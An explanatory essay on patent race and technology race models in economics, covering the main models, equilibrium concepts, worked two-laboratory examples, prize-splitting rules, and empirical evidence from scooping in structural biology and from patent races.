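# Patent races and technology races as models of innovation, and what knowledge sharing does to them

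## What a patent race model describes

In a patent race model, economists treat research as a contest. Two or more firms look for the same discovery, each decides how much to spend on the search, and the first to succeed takes a prize. The prize is usually a patent, the legal right to keep others from making or selling an invention for a limited time. The telephone is a famous example. According to an article on the patent news site IPWatchdog, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for it on the same day, Bell won the patent and built a company on it, and few people now remember Gray.

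Patent race models can describe any contest in which the payoff jumps according to who finishes first, even if no patent is involved. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, follows the economist Partha Dasgupta in calling such contests tournaments, and distinguishes them from research in which each firm gradually lowers its own costs and nobody wins or loses. He points out that the same reasoning applies to managers competing for a vice-presidency.

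### Why economists built these models

Economists wanted to know what kind of market produces the most invention. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) starts from two conflicting traditions. Adam Smith's argument for the invisible hand supports breaking up monopolies and promoting competition. Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, held that, in the long run, a temporary monopoly benefits an economy, and that entry, imitation and further innovation eventually erode it. Deciding between these views requires a model in which the number of rivals can vary and firms adjust their research in response.

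Patent races raise the policy question of whether competing firms do too much research or too little. *Patent races* (Belleflamme, 2014) describes two opposing effects. Rivals with different ideas make it more likely that someone succeeds, and success may come sooner. But if they all pursue the same invention and only one is rewarded, the others' spending is wasted. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the rivals' ideas overlap, so the answer may well differ between industries.

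Data have done little to settle the matter. Belleflamme wrote that empirical work is scarce because patent races are hard to recognise from outside, since firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a competitor. Thirty years earlier, Reinganum (1984) had surveyed the field in *Practical implications of game theoretic models of R&D* to see whether it yielded any testable hypotheses. The models are best used to check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and whether those assumptions fit a given industry has to be checked separately.

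### From one decision-maker to many

In the earliest models, only one firm made decisions. Vickers traces this line from Yoram Barzel's 1968 work to Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz, who studied how a firm should spread its spending over time when a rival might innovate first. The modeller fixed the rival's behaviour in advance, and the firm planned around it.

In Loury's model, each firm chooses a lump sum to commit to research at the start, and chance then determines when it succeeds. Adding rivals makes each firm spend less but raises total spending, and for a given number of firms, each spends more than would be best for society. In Lee and Wilde's *Market structure and innovation* (1980), firms instead spend continuously until one wins, and as a result, adding rivals makes each firm research faster. Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, also in 1980, compared a market that any firm can enter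 with a planner who chooses the number of laboratories and the effort of each.

In these models a firm makes only one decision. Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) allowed firms to adjust their pace continuously, based on the date and everyone's accumulated knowledge. The firms' pace turned out to depend only on the date, and it increased over time. Vickers attributed part of this increase to Reinganum's discounting the costs of research but not the prize. When he discounted both and let the final deadline go to infinity, the firms kept a constant pace, exactly as in a special case of Lee and Wilde's much simpler model.

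By then several economists were complaining that these models did not describe a race. Vickers observed that in a running race, someone who starts well behind may decide that the effort is futile, which leaves the leader free to slow down. This cannot happen in the models from Loury to Reinganum, because past research does not affect a firm's present chances and so no firm is ever ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues made the same objection in 1983, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, and modeled races in which being ahead matters. Grossman and Shapiro (1985) followed with a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition*. Doraszelski (2003) sorts the resulting literature into memoryless, multistage and repeated races.

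### What a modeller has to specify

For all their variety, the models differ mainly in how they fill in four blanks.

The models differ in how discoveries arrive. In the memoryless models, success is random, and a firm that has searched for ten years is no closer to it than a firm that has just started. Fudenberg and colleagues let the chance of success grow with experience in one of their models. Grossman and Shapiro required two successes in sequence, which they suggested thinking of as research and then development. Vickers and Christopher Harris removed chance, so that a given outlay moves a firm a known distance towards the finish.

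Besides choosing between a lump sum and a running expense, the modeller decides how steeply the cost of effort rises with the speed of research. In Reinganum's model, cost rises with the square of speed, so researching twice as fast costs four times as much per unit of time. Grossman and Shapiro attribute this kind of steep rise to the limited supply of promising ideas and talented researchers.

The prize rule determines who gets what. Under winner-takes-all, the first to finish gets everything. Reinganum also considered a consolation payment for imitators. In her model, a larger payment makes every firm research more slowly until the deadline.

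A patent race model also has to specify what rivals can see of each other. Reinganum distinguished knowledge, which is what a firm has learned about its research project, from information, which is what firms know about each other. Grossman and Shapiro's firms always have information about whether a rival has completed the first stage, but seeing that a rival has solved a problem doesn't reveal the solution. In one model by Fudenberg and colleagues, by contrast, firms observe their rivals' work only after a delay, which gives a follower time to catch up before the leader can respond.

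### The vocabulary, with two laboratories

An invented example can illustrate most of the technical terms. Two laboratories are competing for a patent worth 100 million dollars. Each can work slowly, at a cost of 2 million dollars a year, or fast, at 6 million, and keeps paying until one of them wins.

The *hazard rate* is a researcher's chance of success per unit of time, given that the researcher is still searching. Economists also call it speed or effort. A slow laboratory might have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, which gives it about a 1 in 120 chance of success in any month in which it is still searching. A fast one might have a hazard rate of 0.2 a year.

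*Discounting* means counting future money as worth less than money today. At 5 percent a year, a prize of 100 million that arrives in ten years is worth about 61 million now.

With these numbers one can work out what the race is worth to a laboratory, in millions of dollars. (Take the hazard rate times the prize, subtract the yearly cost, and divide by the discount rate plus both laboratories' hazard rates.)

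| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory goes slowly | 32 | 23 |
| Laboratory goes fast | 40 | 31 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. Here the equilibrium is for both laboratories to go fast, since either would drop from 31 to 23 by slowing down alone. Both would get 32 if they slowed down together. Grossman and Shapiro found the same tendency in their model, where competing firms spend more on research than would maximise their joint profit.

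*Subgame perfection*, a refinement that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, keeps only the Nash equilibria in which players would actually carry out any threat if tested. Fudenberg and colleagues show why this matters with a case in which research is profitable for one firm alone but loses money if two firms both persist to the end. If firms could bind themselves, the one with less experience could commit to staying in no matter what, and the leader's best reply would be to leave. Without a binding commitment, this threat is not credible, because if both firms continued, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing pays, and the follower would then have to quit.

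A *Markov perfect equilibrium* is narrower still. Choices depend only on the current state of the race, so nobody can punish past conduct. In the two-laboratory example, the state is the same every morning until someone wins, so each laboratory keeps to one speed, and the only Markov perfect equilibrium is for both to go fast. In more complex models, the state can change during the race. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation* (Das and Klein, 2020) studies two firms choosing between an old method and a new one, and the state that changes is their shared belief that the new method works.

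A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each side keeps, without a court to enforce it, because breaking it would leave that side worse off. Suppose the two laboratories agree to go slowly, and each warns that it will go fast permanently if it catches the other speeding. The warning is believable because both would go fast anyway without a deal. A laboratory that cheats has better odds until its rival notices, and from then on both stay at 31. On the numbers above, cheating leaves a laboratory no better off if its rival notices within about three and a half months. If noticing takes a year, the laboratory gains by cheating, so the agreement fails.

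The example also shows how much a model's results can depend on the choice of equilibrium. The agreement to go slowly is subgame perfect, but an economist who looked only for Markov perfect equilibria would never find it, because it requires the players to remember who cheated. Stafford and Trager (2022) raise this objection against an earlier arms race model in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft on competition between states over artificial intelligence (AI). They grant that restricting attention to Markov perfect equilibrium can reveal what drives each side's incentives, but object that it leaves out the self-enforcing agreements they consider essential to how past competitions went. Some assumptions in the patent race literature have a similar effect. In one of their models, Fudenberg and colleagues required a firm that stops researching to stay out for good, and explained that they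 did so to exclude the effects of repeated play.

### Patent races, arms races and races to a milestone

People use "race" for contests with quite different rewards. In an arms race, each side keeps adding to a stock, and each addition matters less than the one before. In Stafford and Trager's naval example, one more ship changes the balance far less when two enemies have a hundred ships each than when they have one each. An arms race has no finish line, and from a purely material standpoint, both sides can stop building once each can destroy the other.

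The race to build the first nuclear weapon was different. It was a race to a milestone, a threshold of capability that gives a lasting advantage to whoever reaches it first but brings little benefit before then. A state that has almost built a bomb has very little to show for it, and then the last breakthrough increases its power all at once.

The reward in a patent race also comes all at once. In Grossman and Shapiro's version, the first-stage result is valuable only because a firm needs it to begin the second stage. A patent race differs from a military race mostly in what happens to the loser, who in the standard model loses the money spent on research but is otherwise no worse off. In a military race, a state that loses may be exposed for decades, and careless work by one contestant may hurt all of them.

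Stafford and Trager place AI between the two military cases but closer to the bomb. Ordinary advances bring benefits as they come, in defence and in commerce, while a sufficiently powerful system might bring a sudden and lasting advantage. The sudden advantage is a conjecture, based on a 1960s argument that a machine able to improve itself could quickly pull far ahead. They concede that nothing guarantees this, because the returns to each improvement may shrink. If they shrink, the comparison with an arms race becomes stronger.

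Stafford and Trager say that, apart from the size of the prize, their model differs from patent races and other race models because contestants can share research results with each other in every period, and sometimes have reason to. Sharing would be pointless in the memoryless models because, as Doraszelski explains, accumulated knowledge has no value in them. But Grossman and Shapiro had already asked in 1985 when a leader would license its first-stage result to the firm behind it, and when two firms would do the early research together. What happens to a race when rivals can share results before anyone has finished, and does it matter whether they can do so once or repeatedly?

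## How rivalry sets the speed of research when nobody can be ahead

In the memoryless races, where nobody can build up a lead, a rival matters only because it might finish first. These races therefore show how much rivalry alone speeds up research, and what the extra speed costs.

### What a place in the race is worth

Two firms compete for a prize worth W. The first succeeds at hazard rate p and pays c(p) a year until somebody wins. Its rival succeeds at hazard rate q, and both discount at rate r a year. V is the present value of the first firm's expected winnings minus its expected spending.

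Grossman and Shapiro treat this place as an asset, like a share in a company. An asset worth V should return rV a year. Here the return consists of the research bill, c(p), which the firm pays, plus the gains and losses from the race ending. At rate p the firm wins and trades a place worth V for a prize worth W. At rate q its rival wins and the place becomes worthless. Adding these up gives

rV = −c(p) + p(W − V) − qV

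and collecting the terms in V gives

V = (pW − c(p)) / (r + p + q)

which is the formula behind the earlier table for two laboratories.

The firm still has to choose its speed. Working slightly faster adds to the yearly bill at the rate c'(p), the marginal cost of speed, and makes a gain of W − V slightly more likely. The firm does best where the two balance:

c'(p) = W − V

A firm that wins gains W − V rather than W, because it gives up a place in the race that was already worth V. A higher V therefore gives a firm less reason to hurry.

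If the rival speeds up, V falls, because q appears only in the denominator of its formula. The prize is as large as before, so the difference between W and V grows, and it becomes worthwhile for the first firm to spend more on speed. The rival responds to the first firm in the same way. Economists say that such firms have upward-sloping reaction curves. Grossman and Shapiro note that a firm reacts like this if and only if its rival's success lowers the firm's own expected payoff. If losers could copy the discovery and profit enough from it, a faster rival would raise the firm's expected payoff, and the firm would slow down.

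### The race in numbers

Suppose the prize is 100 million dollars, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and the yearly cost is 50p² million dollars, so doubling the speed quadruples the cost. The marginal cost is then 100p, and the rule for choosing speed becomes V = 100(1 − p).

For one firm alone, q is zero. Substituting the rule into the formula for V gives 5p² + p − 1 = 0, so p is about 0.358 and the firm is worth 64.2 million.

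When two firms race, p and q are equal, and the same substitution gives 15p² − 9p − 1 = 0. Each firm works at p = 0.696 and is worth 30.4 million, so the pair is worth 60.8 million.

Two coordinated firms act like a single owner running both laboratories. The owner's place in the race is worth J = (2pW − 2c(p)) / (r + 2p). The owner gives up all of J when either laboratory succeeds, so it chooses p to satisfy 100p = 100 − J. Substituting for J gives 10p² + p − 1 = 0. Each laboratory therefore works at p = 0.270, and the pair is worth 73.0 million.

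The expected time to discovery is one divided by the sum of the hazard rates. In the table below, money is in millions of dollars, discounted to the start of the race. The last three columns are totals for all the firms in the row.

| | Speed per firm | Expected time to discovery | Expected prize | Expected spending | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 0.358 | 2.8 years | 78.2 | 14.0 | 64.2 |
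| Two firms, coordinated | 0.270 | 1.9 years | 84.4 | 11.4 | 73.0 |
| Two firms, racing | 0.696 | 0.7 years | 93.3 | 32.5 | 60.8 |

The coordinated pair does better than the single firm because cost rises steeply with speed. Two laboratories working at a moderate pace finish sooner and spend less than one working fast. Racing brings the discovery forward by about another 14 months. Getting the prize earlier is worth 8.9 million to the pair but costs them an extra 21.1 million. Together, the two racing firms are worth less than one firm with a single laboratory.

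The firms don't both stay at 0.270 because, if one did, the other's best reply would be 0.567, which would raise its own value from 36.5 million to 43.3 million and cut the slower firm's to 24.9 million. The slower firm's best reply to 0.567 is 0.667, the other firm's best reply to that is 0.690, and the replies converge on 0.696. The escalation stops there because each further increase in a rival's speed reduces V by less, while the marginal cost of speed keeps rising.

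### Paying once or paying while the race lasts

The calculation so far follows Lee and Wilde, whose firms pay for research until someone succeeds. Loury's firms pay once, at the start. In the same notation, a firm in Loury's race expects

pW / (r + p + q) − c(p)

and nothing it pays depends on how long the race turns out to be.

That difference alone changes how firms respond to new rivals. In both models, extra speed is useful only while the race is on, and more rivals mean a shorter race. Lee and Wilde's firm also pays for the extra speed only while the race is on, so a shorter race shrinks the benefit and the cost in the same proportion. The growing gap between W and V then leads the firm to speed up. Loury's firm has already paid in full, so a shorter race means less use from the same outlay. Once there are two or more equal firms, this loss outweighs the effect of the growing gap, and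 each firm buys less speed as others join.

The next table shows the example under both versions, with 50p² as a yearly cost in one and a single payment in the other. Spending is again in millions of dollars, discounted to the start.

| Number of firms | Speed per firm, paying once | Speed per firm, paying while it lasts | Expected spending per firm, paying once | Expected spending per firm, paying while it lasts |
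|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.358 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.696 | 12.4 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 0.463 | 0.809 | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.862 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.296 | 0.948 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The first row shows an exception to Loury's result. A firm that pays once will spend more to go faster when its rivals speed up slightly, if its own hazard rate exceeds the discount rate plus all its rivals' hazard rates combined. A firm alone easily meets this condition, so a first competitor can lead it to spend more. With two or more equal firms, none can meet it.

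From two firms onwards, the speed columns move in opposite directions, and Kamien and Schwartz described the two results as opposites. Vickers thought this somewhat misleading, because one result concerns a single payment and the other a yearly bill. He cited Reinganum's observation that in Lee and Wilde's model, a firm's expected total spending may well fall as rivals join, because the race ends sooner. In this example, as the number of firms rises from two to ten, spending per firm falls in both versions, while the industry's total rises in both.

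Real research involves both kinds of cost, since a firm buys its laboratory at the outset and pays its researchers for as long as the work continues. Vickers sketched a model with both and could not establish whether more firms would raise or lower each firm's effort. Whether competition makes each firm research harder therefore depends partly on how firms pay for research. The claim that competition brings the discovery sooner is safer, because it holds in both models.

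### When firms can change their minds, and when one already has a product

The firms above choose a speed once and keep to it. Reinganum let her firms revise their speed, but that freedom would make little difference here, because a firm that finds 0.696 best at the start will also find it best later.

But if both firms must abandon the project at a fixed deadline, their speeds rise as it approaches. At the deadline, a place in the race is worth nothing, so V is zero and the rule becomes c'(p) = W. In the example, speeds rise from about 0.696, when the deadline is far away, to 1.0 when it arrives. Reinganum's original model has such a deadline, which accounts for part of the rising effort in it. She warned that another of her results, that effort does not depend on accumulated knowledge, would not hold under other assumptions about how discoveries arrive.

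The rule also covers a race between an established seller and a newcomer. Suppose one firm earns 5 million a year from an old product that the discovery will make obsolete. Those profits make staying in the race more valuable, so the firm has less to gain by ending it. It works at 0.660 and the newcomer at 0.688. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, traces this effect to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 observation that a monopolist who innovates partly replaces its own profits. Reinganum built it into a memoryless race in 1983. The result can reverse if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, because the established seller then has a monopoly to protect. Gilbert reports that one can easily construct plausible examples in which the established seller invests more than twice as much as the newcomer.

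### When the race is too fast for society, and when it is too slow

In the example, racing costs the two firms a combined 12.1 million. Whether society also loses depends on how the prize compares with the discovery's social value, which is the total gain to everyone, including the winner.

If the two are equal, the coordinated pace is also the best pace for society, and the race is too fast. When a firm speeds up, it counts the increase in its own chance of winning but ignores the reduction in its rival's. Part of its gain is therefore a transfer from the other firm, which does not benefit society. Loury reached the same conclusion for firms that pay once, and it still holds with Lee and Wilde's change to the costs.

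Loury also found that too many firms enter. Suppose joining the race in the example costs 5 million, and firms then pay for research as they go. Firms keep entering as long as a place is worth more than the fee. Each place is worth 5.2 million with ten firms in the race and would be worth 4.7 million with eleven, so ten enter. After fees, the ten places are worth about 2 million in total. A planner who valued the discovery at 100 million would open two laboratories, for a net gain of 63 million.

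Excessive entry can be a problem even when firms don't duplicate each other's work. In the simple probability model of *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, firms that can discover different things may together produce too much knowledge, even though each does less research than is desirable. A regulator who looked only at a typical firm's research budget could therefore misjudge the whole industry.

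The cost assumption also affects the size of laboratories. If a laboratory must reach a certain size to be efficient, free entry leaves each one too small in Loury's model but larger than its most efficient size in Lee and Wilde's. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that competition can push research beyond the social optimum, and that a market may research too fast while taking too few risks. Vickers explains that firms in their model ignore their own effect on the industry's pace. This leaves each laboratory at its efficient size, but the market may still have more or fewer laboratories than a planner would choose.

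All these calculations assume that one laboratory's luck is independent of another's, which would not be true if both were following the same lead. Vickers found that fewer firms stay active as their luck becomes more closely linked, and that their research effort rises only under some conditions.

The race can also be too slow, because a winner rarely collects everything a discovery is worth. Customers may pay less than they would have been willing to, and other researchers may build on the result. In the two-firm example, 0.696 would be the right speed for a discovery worth about 554 million to society, five and a half times the prize. The race is too fast if the discovery is worth less than that, and too slow if it is worth more.

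If the discovery is worth more than another threshold, about 236 million, society does better with the race than with two firms that coordinate to maximise their own profit. So between 236 and 554 million, the firms are racing too fast, but a competition authority would still be right to stop them from agreeing to slow down.

Gilbert reports that most studies find a higher social than private return on research, and that in many industries patents give little protection. Both findings count against assuming that the prize matches the social value. They don't show that races are generally too slow, because racing makes up for some of the difference, and in the example it makes up for a lot. The prize can also exceed what society gains, as when a newcomer's product is only slightly better than the old one and its prize consists largely of profits taken from an established seller. Overspending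 is therefore a firm result when the prize equals or exceeds the social value, but when the prize is smaller, the result depends on the numbers.

### What a race without memory leaves out

The memoryless models assume that the time a firm needs to succeed follows an exponential distribution. The probability that a firm working at hazard rate p has made no discovery after t years is e^(−pt). When p is 0.696, a firm can expect to wait about another 17 months for its own success, whether it has just started or has already failed for five years.

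This could describe some searches fairly well. A firm that tests compounds at random from an enormous collection learns little about the next one from each failure. Gilbert accepts that the exponential model may approximate some industries, but warns that its results do not carry over to other plausible ways of making discoveries. Economists still use it for parts of the research process. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) assumes that a firm makes no progress until a breakthrough arrives at random, after which the innovation grows more valuable while the firm decides when to patent it.

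Neither of the two racing firms can lead, because there is no progress before the breakthrough. Each firm's place in the race therefore stays worth 30.4 million, whatever either firm has already done. A firm that was willing to enter has no reason to give up later, and Fudenberg and colleagues point out that in such models the firms compete vigorously until the discovery.

The firms also have no partial progress to share, since the notebooks from five years of unsuccessful work would not improve a rival's chances. Letting them exchange notebooks, once or in every period, would therefore change neither their speeds nor their profits. The finished discovery would be valuable to a rival, but the race ends when one firm makes it. The two firms could still gain 12.1 million between them by agreeing to work more slowly, but that would mean limiting effort rather than sharing knowledge.

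## What the winner takes and what the losers keep

Racing costs the two firms in the example a combined 12.1 million dollars, because under winner-takes-all one firm's win makes the other's place in the race worthless. If the loser keeps something, each firm's win does less damage to the other, and both have less reason to hurry.

### Splitting a prize of 100 million

Let L be what a firm receives when its rival succeeds. Its place in the race is then worth

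V = (pW + qL − c(p)) / (r + p + q)

and the rule for choosing speed is still c'(p) = W − V. Suppose the total stays at 100 million, so that every million for the loser comes out of the winner's prize. Two equal firms are equally likely to win, so at any given speed the split doesn't change what either can expect to collect. It changes only how much a firm gains by finishing first. With the same costs and discount rate as before, the speed of each firm solves

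150p² + (110 − 2W)p − 0.1W = 0

The table gives the results, with money in millions of dollars. The last column shows what the discovery would have to be worth to society for that pace to be best.

| Winner's and loser's shares | Speed per firm | Expected time to discovery | Value of the race to both firms | Social value that justifies this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.696 | 0.7 years | 60.8 | 554 |
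| 80 and 20 | 0.451 | 1.1 years | 69.7 | 249 |
| 70 and 30 | 0.338 | 1.5 years | 72.4 | 148 |
| 63.5 and 36.5 | 0.270 | 1.9 years | 73.0 | 100 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.152 | 3.3 years | 69.5 | 38 |

If the winner gets about 63.5 million and the loser about 36.5 million, the firms work at the same speed and earn the same profit as they would under full coordination. At the coordinated pace, being in the race is worth 36.5 million to each firm, so a payment of that amount leaves a firm no worse off when its rival succeeds. A firm that speeds up therefore takes nothing from the other, and the speed that is best for one firm is also best for the pair. Neither has to promise to hold back or check that the other is doing so. Some AI race models use the same effect by having developers share the prize.

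An equal split weakens the incentive to do research too much. Each firm's position in the race is then worth 34.8 million before a discovery and 50 million after one. A firm gains the same 15.2 million whichever firm makes the discovery, but it pays only for its own research, so both hold back on research. If one sped up, the other would slow down, which is the opposite of the escalation under winner-takes-all.

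The split that is best for the firms may not be best for society. If the discovery is worth 300 million to society, the best speed is 0.5 per firm, and a split of about 84 to 16 produces that speed. Whoever sets the rule has to know roughly what the discovery is worth and how quickly costs rise with speed, and both are hard to estimate before the discovery is made.

### When the loser has to make the invention too

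In the table, the loser gets its share without doing anything more, but in practice it might have to earn it. For example, patent law could allow a firm that later makes the same invention independently to sell it alongside the first inventor. Some law and economics scholars have argued that this more permissive rule is better for society under mild conditions. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, defend the stricter winner-takes-all rule. They argue that the permissive rule may turn the race into a waiting game and may lead firms to spend money inventing what already exists. In their model, winner-takes-all is preferable in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

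Both costs appear in the two-firm example. Suppose the invention earns 10 million a year, which is worth 100 million at a discount rate of 10 percent, and each firm earns 5 million a year once both have it. After the first success, the other firm works alone at a speed of 0.232 and takes a little over four years on average to duplicate the invention. At the moment of the first success, the winner's position is worth 65.1 million and the loser's is worth 26.8 million. Together they are worth 8.1 million less than the full 100 million, and the difference is the expected cost of inventing the same thing twice. Before the first success, each firm works at a speed of 0.323, less than half its speed under winner-takes-all, so the discovery takes about a year and a half instead of 0.7 years.

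Even so, the permissive rule is better for the firms, because the race is worth 65.6 million to the pair instead of 60.8 million. If the invention is worth no more to society than the firms can earn from it, the permissive rule is better for society too. Winner-takes-all is better for society if the invention is worth more than about 171 million, because the delay then costs more than the slower pace saves. This calculation leaves out price competition. Two sellers would probably charge less than one, which would help customers but leave less profit to race for.

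The case for winner-takes-all is strongest when inventions are worth much more to society than their inventors collect. Most of the studies Gilbert surveyed found higher social than private returns, which counts in its favour. Belleflamme reports a suggestion that patents should be broad in fields such as computing and telecommunications, where firms' ideas overlap less.

### An established seller against a newcomer

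The prize rule also matters when one of the firms already has profits to lose. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist will outspend a newcomer to keep its monopoly, but a year later Reinganum argued that it will spend less than the newcomer.

Suppose again that an established seller earns 5 million a year from an old product and will have a business worth 100 million if it makes the discovery itself. If the newcomer makes the discovery first, the two firms may compete, and they would then earn less together than a single seller would.

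In Gilbert and Newbery's version, the firm that spends more always gets the patent, as in an auction. A firm will pay up to the difference between its payoffs from winning and losing. In Reinganum's version, spending more only improves a firm's odds. The next table applies both versions to the same payoffs, in millions of dollars.

| If the newcomer wins | Most that each firm would bid | Speed when success is random |
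|---|---|---|
| Newcomer gets 100, seller keeps 0 | Seller 100, newcomer 100 | Seller 0.660, newcomer 0.688 |
| Newcomer gets 90, seller keeps 5 | Seller 95, newcomer 90 | Seller 0.622, newcomer 0.627 |
| Newcomer gets 50, seller keeps 25 | Seller 75, newcomer 50 | Seller 0.468, newcomer 0.376 |

The auction and the random race give different results in the middle row. In the auction, the established seller outbids the newcomer and is certain to get the patent. In the random race, the newcomer works slightly faster and is slightly more likely to win. The results differ because discovery takes time in the random race, so the seller can prolong its old profits by holding back. In the auction, somebody gets the patent straight away even if the seller holds back.

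Chance alone does not produce Reinganum's result. In the bottom row, the seller would lose 75 million if the newcomer won, while the newcomer would gain only 50 million, and the seller works faster even though success is random. Reinganum's effect is small in this example because the race lasts less than a year, which leaves little existing income to protect. The effect would matter more in a field where discoveries take decades.

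The outcome also depends on whether new firms can enter the race. According to *Innovation by leaders without winner-take-all*, Reinganum found in 1985 that a leading firm invests less than each follower when the number of rivals is fixed, and Etro found the reverse in 2004 for races that firms can enter freely. This is probably because a leader that holds back leaves room for more rivals to enter, so holding back doesn't make its old profits last longer. The same paper argues that both predictions may change if the firms share the rewards.

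A leader may also behave differently as its lead grows. *Leadership Cycles* (Denicolò and Zanchettin, 2010) models an industry in which a new leader does much of the research at first to extend its lead. After several successes it invests less, and eventually it stops. A newcomer then overtakes it, and the cycle begins again. A study that observed such an industry at only one point in the cycle could find support for either side of the debate.

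### What scientists lose when someone else publishes first

Measuring how much winners take in practice requires cases in which two teams did the same work and one finished first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found such cases in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists upload each structure they solve to the Protein Data Bank, usually around the time they submit a paper. The data bank keeps the structure secret until publication, typically two to six months later. If two teams upload the same or a very similar molecule before either structure becomes public, each must have finished without seeing the other's result.

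Between 1999 and 2017, Hill and Stein counted 1,611 such races, involving about 5 percent of all projects. In one of them, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of an enzyme complex in March 2013, a week before a team at Leiden University did. The Irvine structure became public in June and the Leiden structure in August. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations over five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

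On average, the losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning one and was about 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The losing paper still received about 44 percent of the pair's citations, whereas it would receive none in a winner-takes-all model.

Teams from the top 50 universities won more often than they lost, as did teams from North America and Europe, so winning was not entirely a matter of luck. But these differences explain little of the citation penalty for losing, since controlling for the teams' characteristics lowered it only from 24.5 to 20.8 percent. Unmeasured differences could still matter, but they would have to be much larger than the measured ones.

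Most of the citation penalty for losing came from which journal published the paper. In races where both papers reached ranked journals, the loser received 16 percent fewer citations, but the gap fell to 4 percent when Hill and Stein accounted for the journal. Editors therefore have a good deal of control over how credit is divided between winners and losers. Some journals now offer a grace period in which they will still consider a paper after another team has published the same main result.

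Dasgupta and Paul David pointed out in 1994 that a team in second place can't prove it would have finished without reading the winner's paper, which is an argument for giving all the credit to the first team. A secret, dated upload largely solves that problem, and may be one reason losers keep so much in this field.

The 44 percent figure covers only one paper. Scooped scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations to their other work over the next five years. Scooped novices received 34 percent fewer, and were 12 percent less likely to publish again in the biomedical literature during that time. For novices, the race may therefore be closer to winner-takes-all than the citation shares suggest.

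Reputation also affects the split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 percent of the pair's citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent. A well-known team can therefore come second and still get more than half the citations, so the two teams in a race may be competing for quite different rewards.

A scientist's effort depends on what she expects to lose. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of getting scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, compared with 3 percent in the data. They expected a scooped paper to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner's, nearly three times the actual penalty. Counting citations alone, they believed the split between the winner and the loser was about 71 to 29, when it was about 56 to 44. In the two-firm example, the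 believed split leads to a speed of 0.35 and the real one to 0.20. Only 9 percent of the scientists contacted took part, and those who worry about being scooped may have been more likely to reply. Still, the gap is large, and mistaken beliefs could explain a good part of the hurry. In a companion paper, Hill and Stein found that competition to publish first leads scientists to rush and lowers the quality of their work.

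These races provide little evidence of how teams respond to each other, because both teams had finished their research before either lost. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure when they were scooped. Those teams took 1.4 years longer from data to upload than teams scooped later. They used some of that time to add structures and more analysis of what the protein does, and some teams built on the winner's result. A team scooped early can thus change its project to save part of its value, though a company that loses a patent race may have less room to do so.

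### How much a patent protects

Scientists cannot patent a protein structure, so the share they keep is only a loose guide to what firms keep. The best evidence on firms comes from surveys of how they profit from their inventions. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed firms in more than one hundred manufacturing industries. In 1994, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. The laboratories rated patents as effective for about 35 percent of their product inventions, compared with roughly half for secrecy and half for reaching the market first. In most industries, they relied on patents less than on any other method.

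This doesn't fit well with a model in which the patent is the whole prize. If patents often fail to keep rivals out, the second firm to finish can usually sell something, so its payoff L is above zero. But the survey doesn't show that finishing second is nearly as good as finishing first. A firm that reaches the market early benefits until a rival catches up, so a two-year lead earns it more than a two-month lead, whereas in a standard patent race both leads earn the same.

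Losing a patent race seems to matter a great deal to firms. Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn identified patent races by looking for applications that examiners rejected for lack of novelty. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), which appears to summarise their work, reports that 10 to 11 percent of all patents were in races, and 16 percent of computing patents. Winners did 14 percent more follow-up innovation, while losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention. By comparison, being scooped raised the chance that a structural biologist would abandon a project by only 20 percent. Part of that difference must come from timing, since the biologists had already done the work and only had to publish it. Even so, patent races look closer to winner-takes-all than scientific ones. The losers who carried on had to find another technical route around the winner's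 patent, which took more work and might not succeed.

### Do inventors and firms race at all?

Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argues that inventions rarely come from one person with a rare idea. He cites surveys of hundreds of important technologies, which show that two or more independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. This is a problem for the usual defence of patents, because an invention that several teams are about to make doesn't need a monopoly to exist. Lemley suggests that patents might instead be useful because they encourage races, which economists usually deride as wasteful. He concludes that this argument has some logic but does not fully justify current patent law.

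In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson argue that Lemley gets the facts wrong about several famous inventions, including Edison's, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Watt's steam engine. Lemley replied in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that these inventors made important but incremental contributions, often at about the same time as others who are now less well known. The dispute over famous names does little to weaken the surveys, which cover far more inventions.

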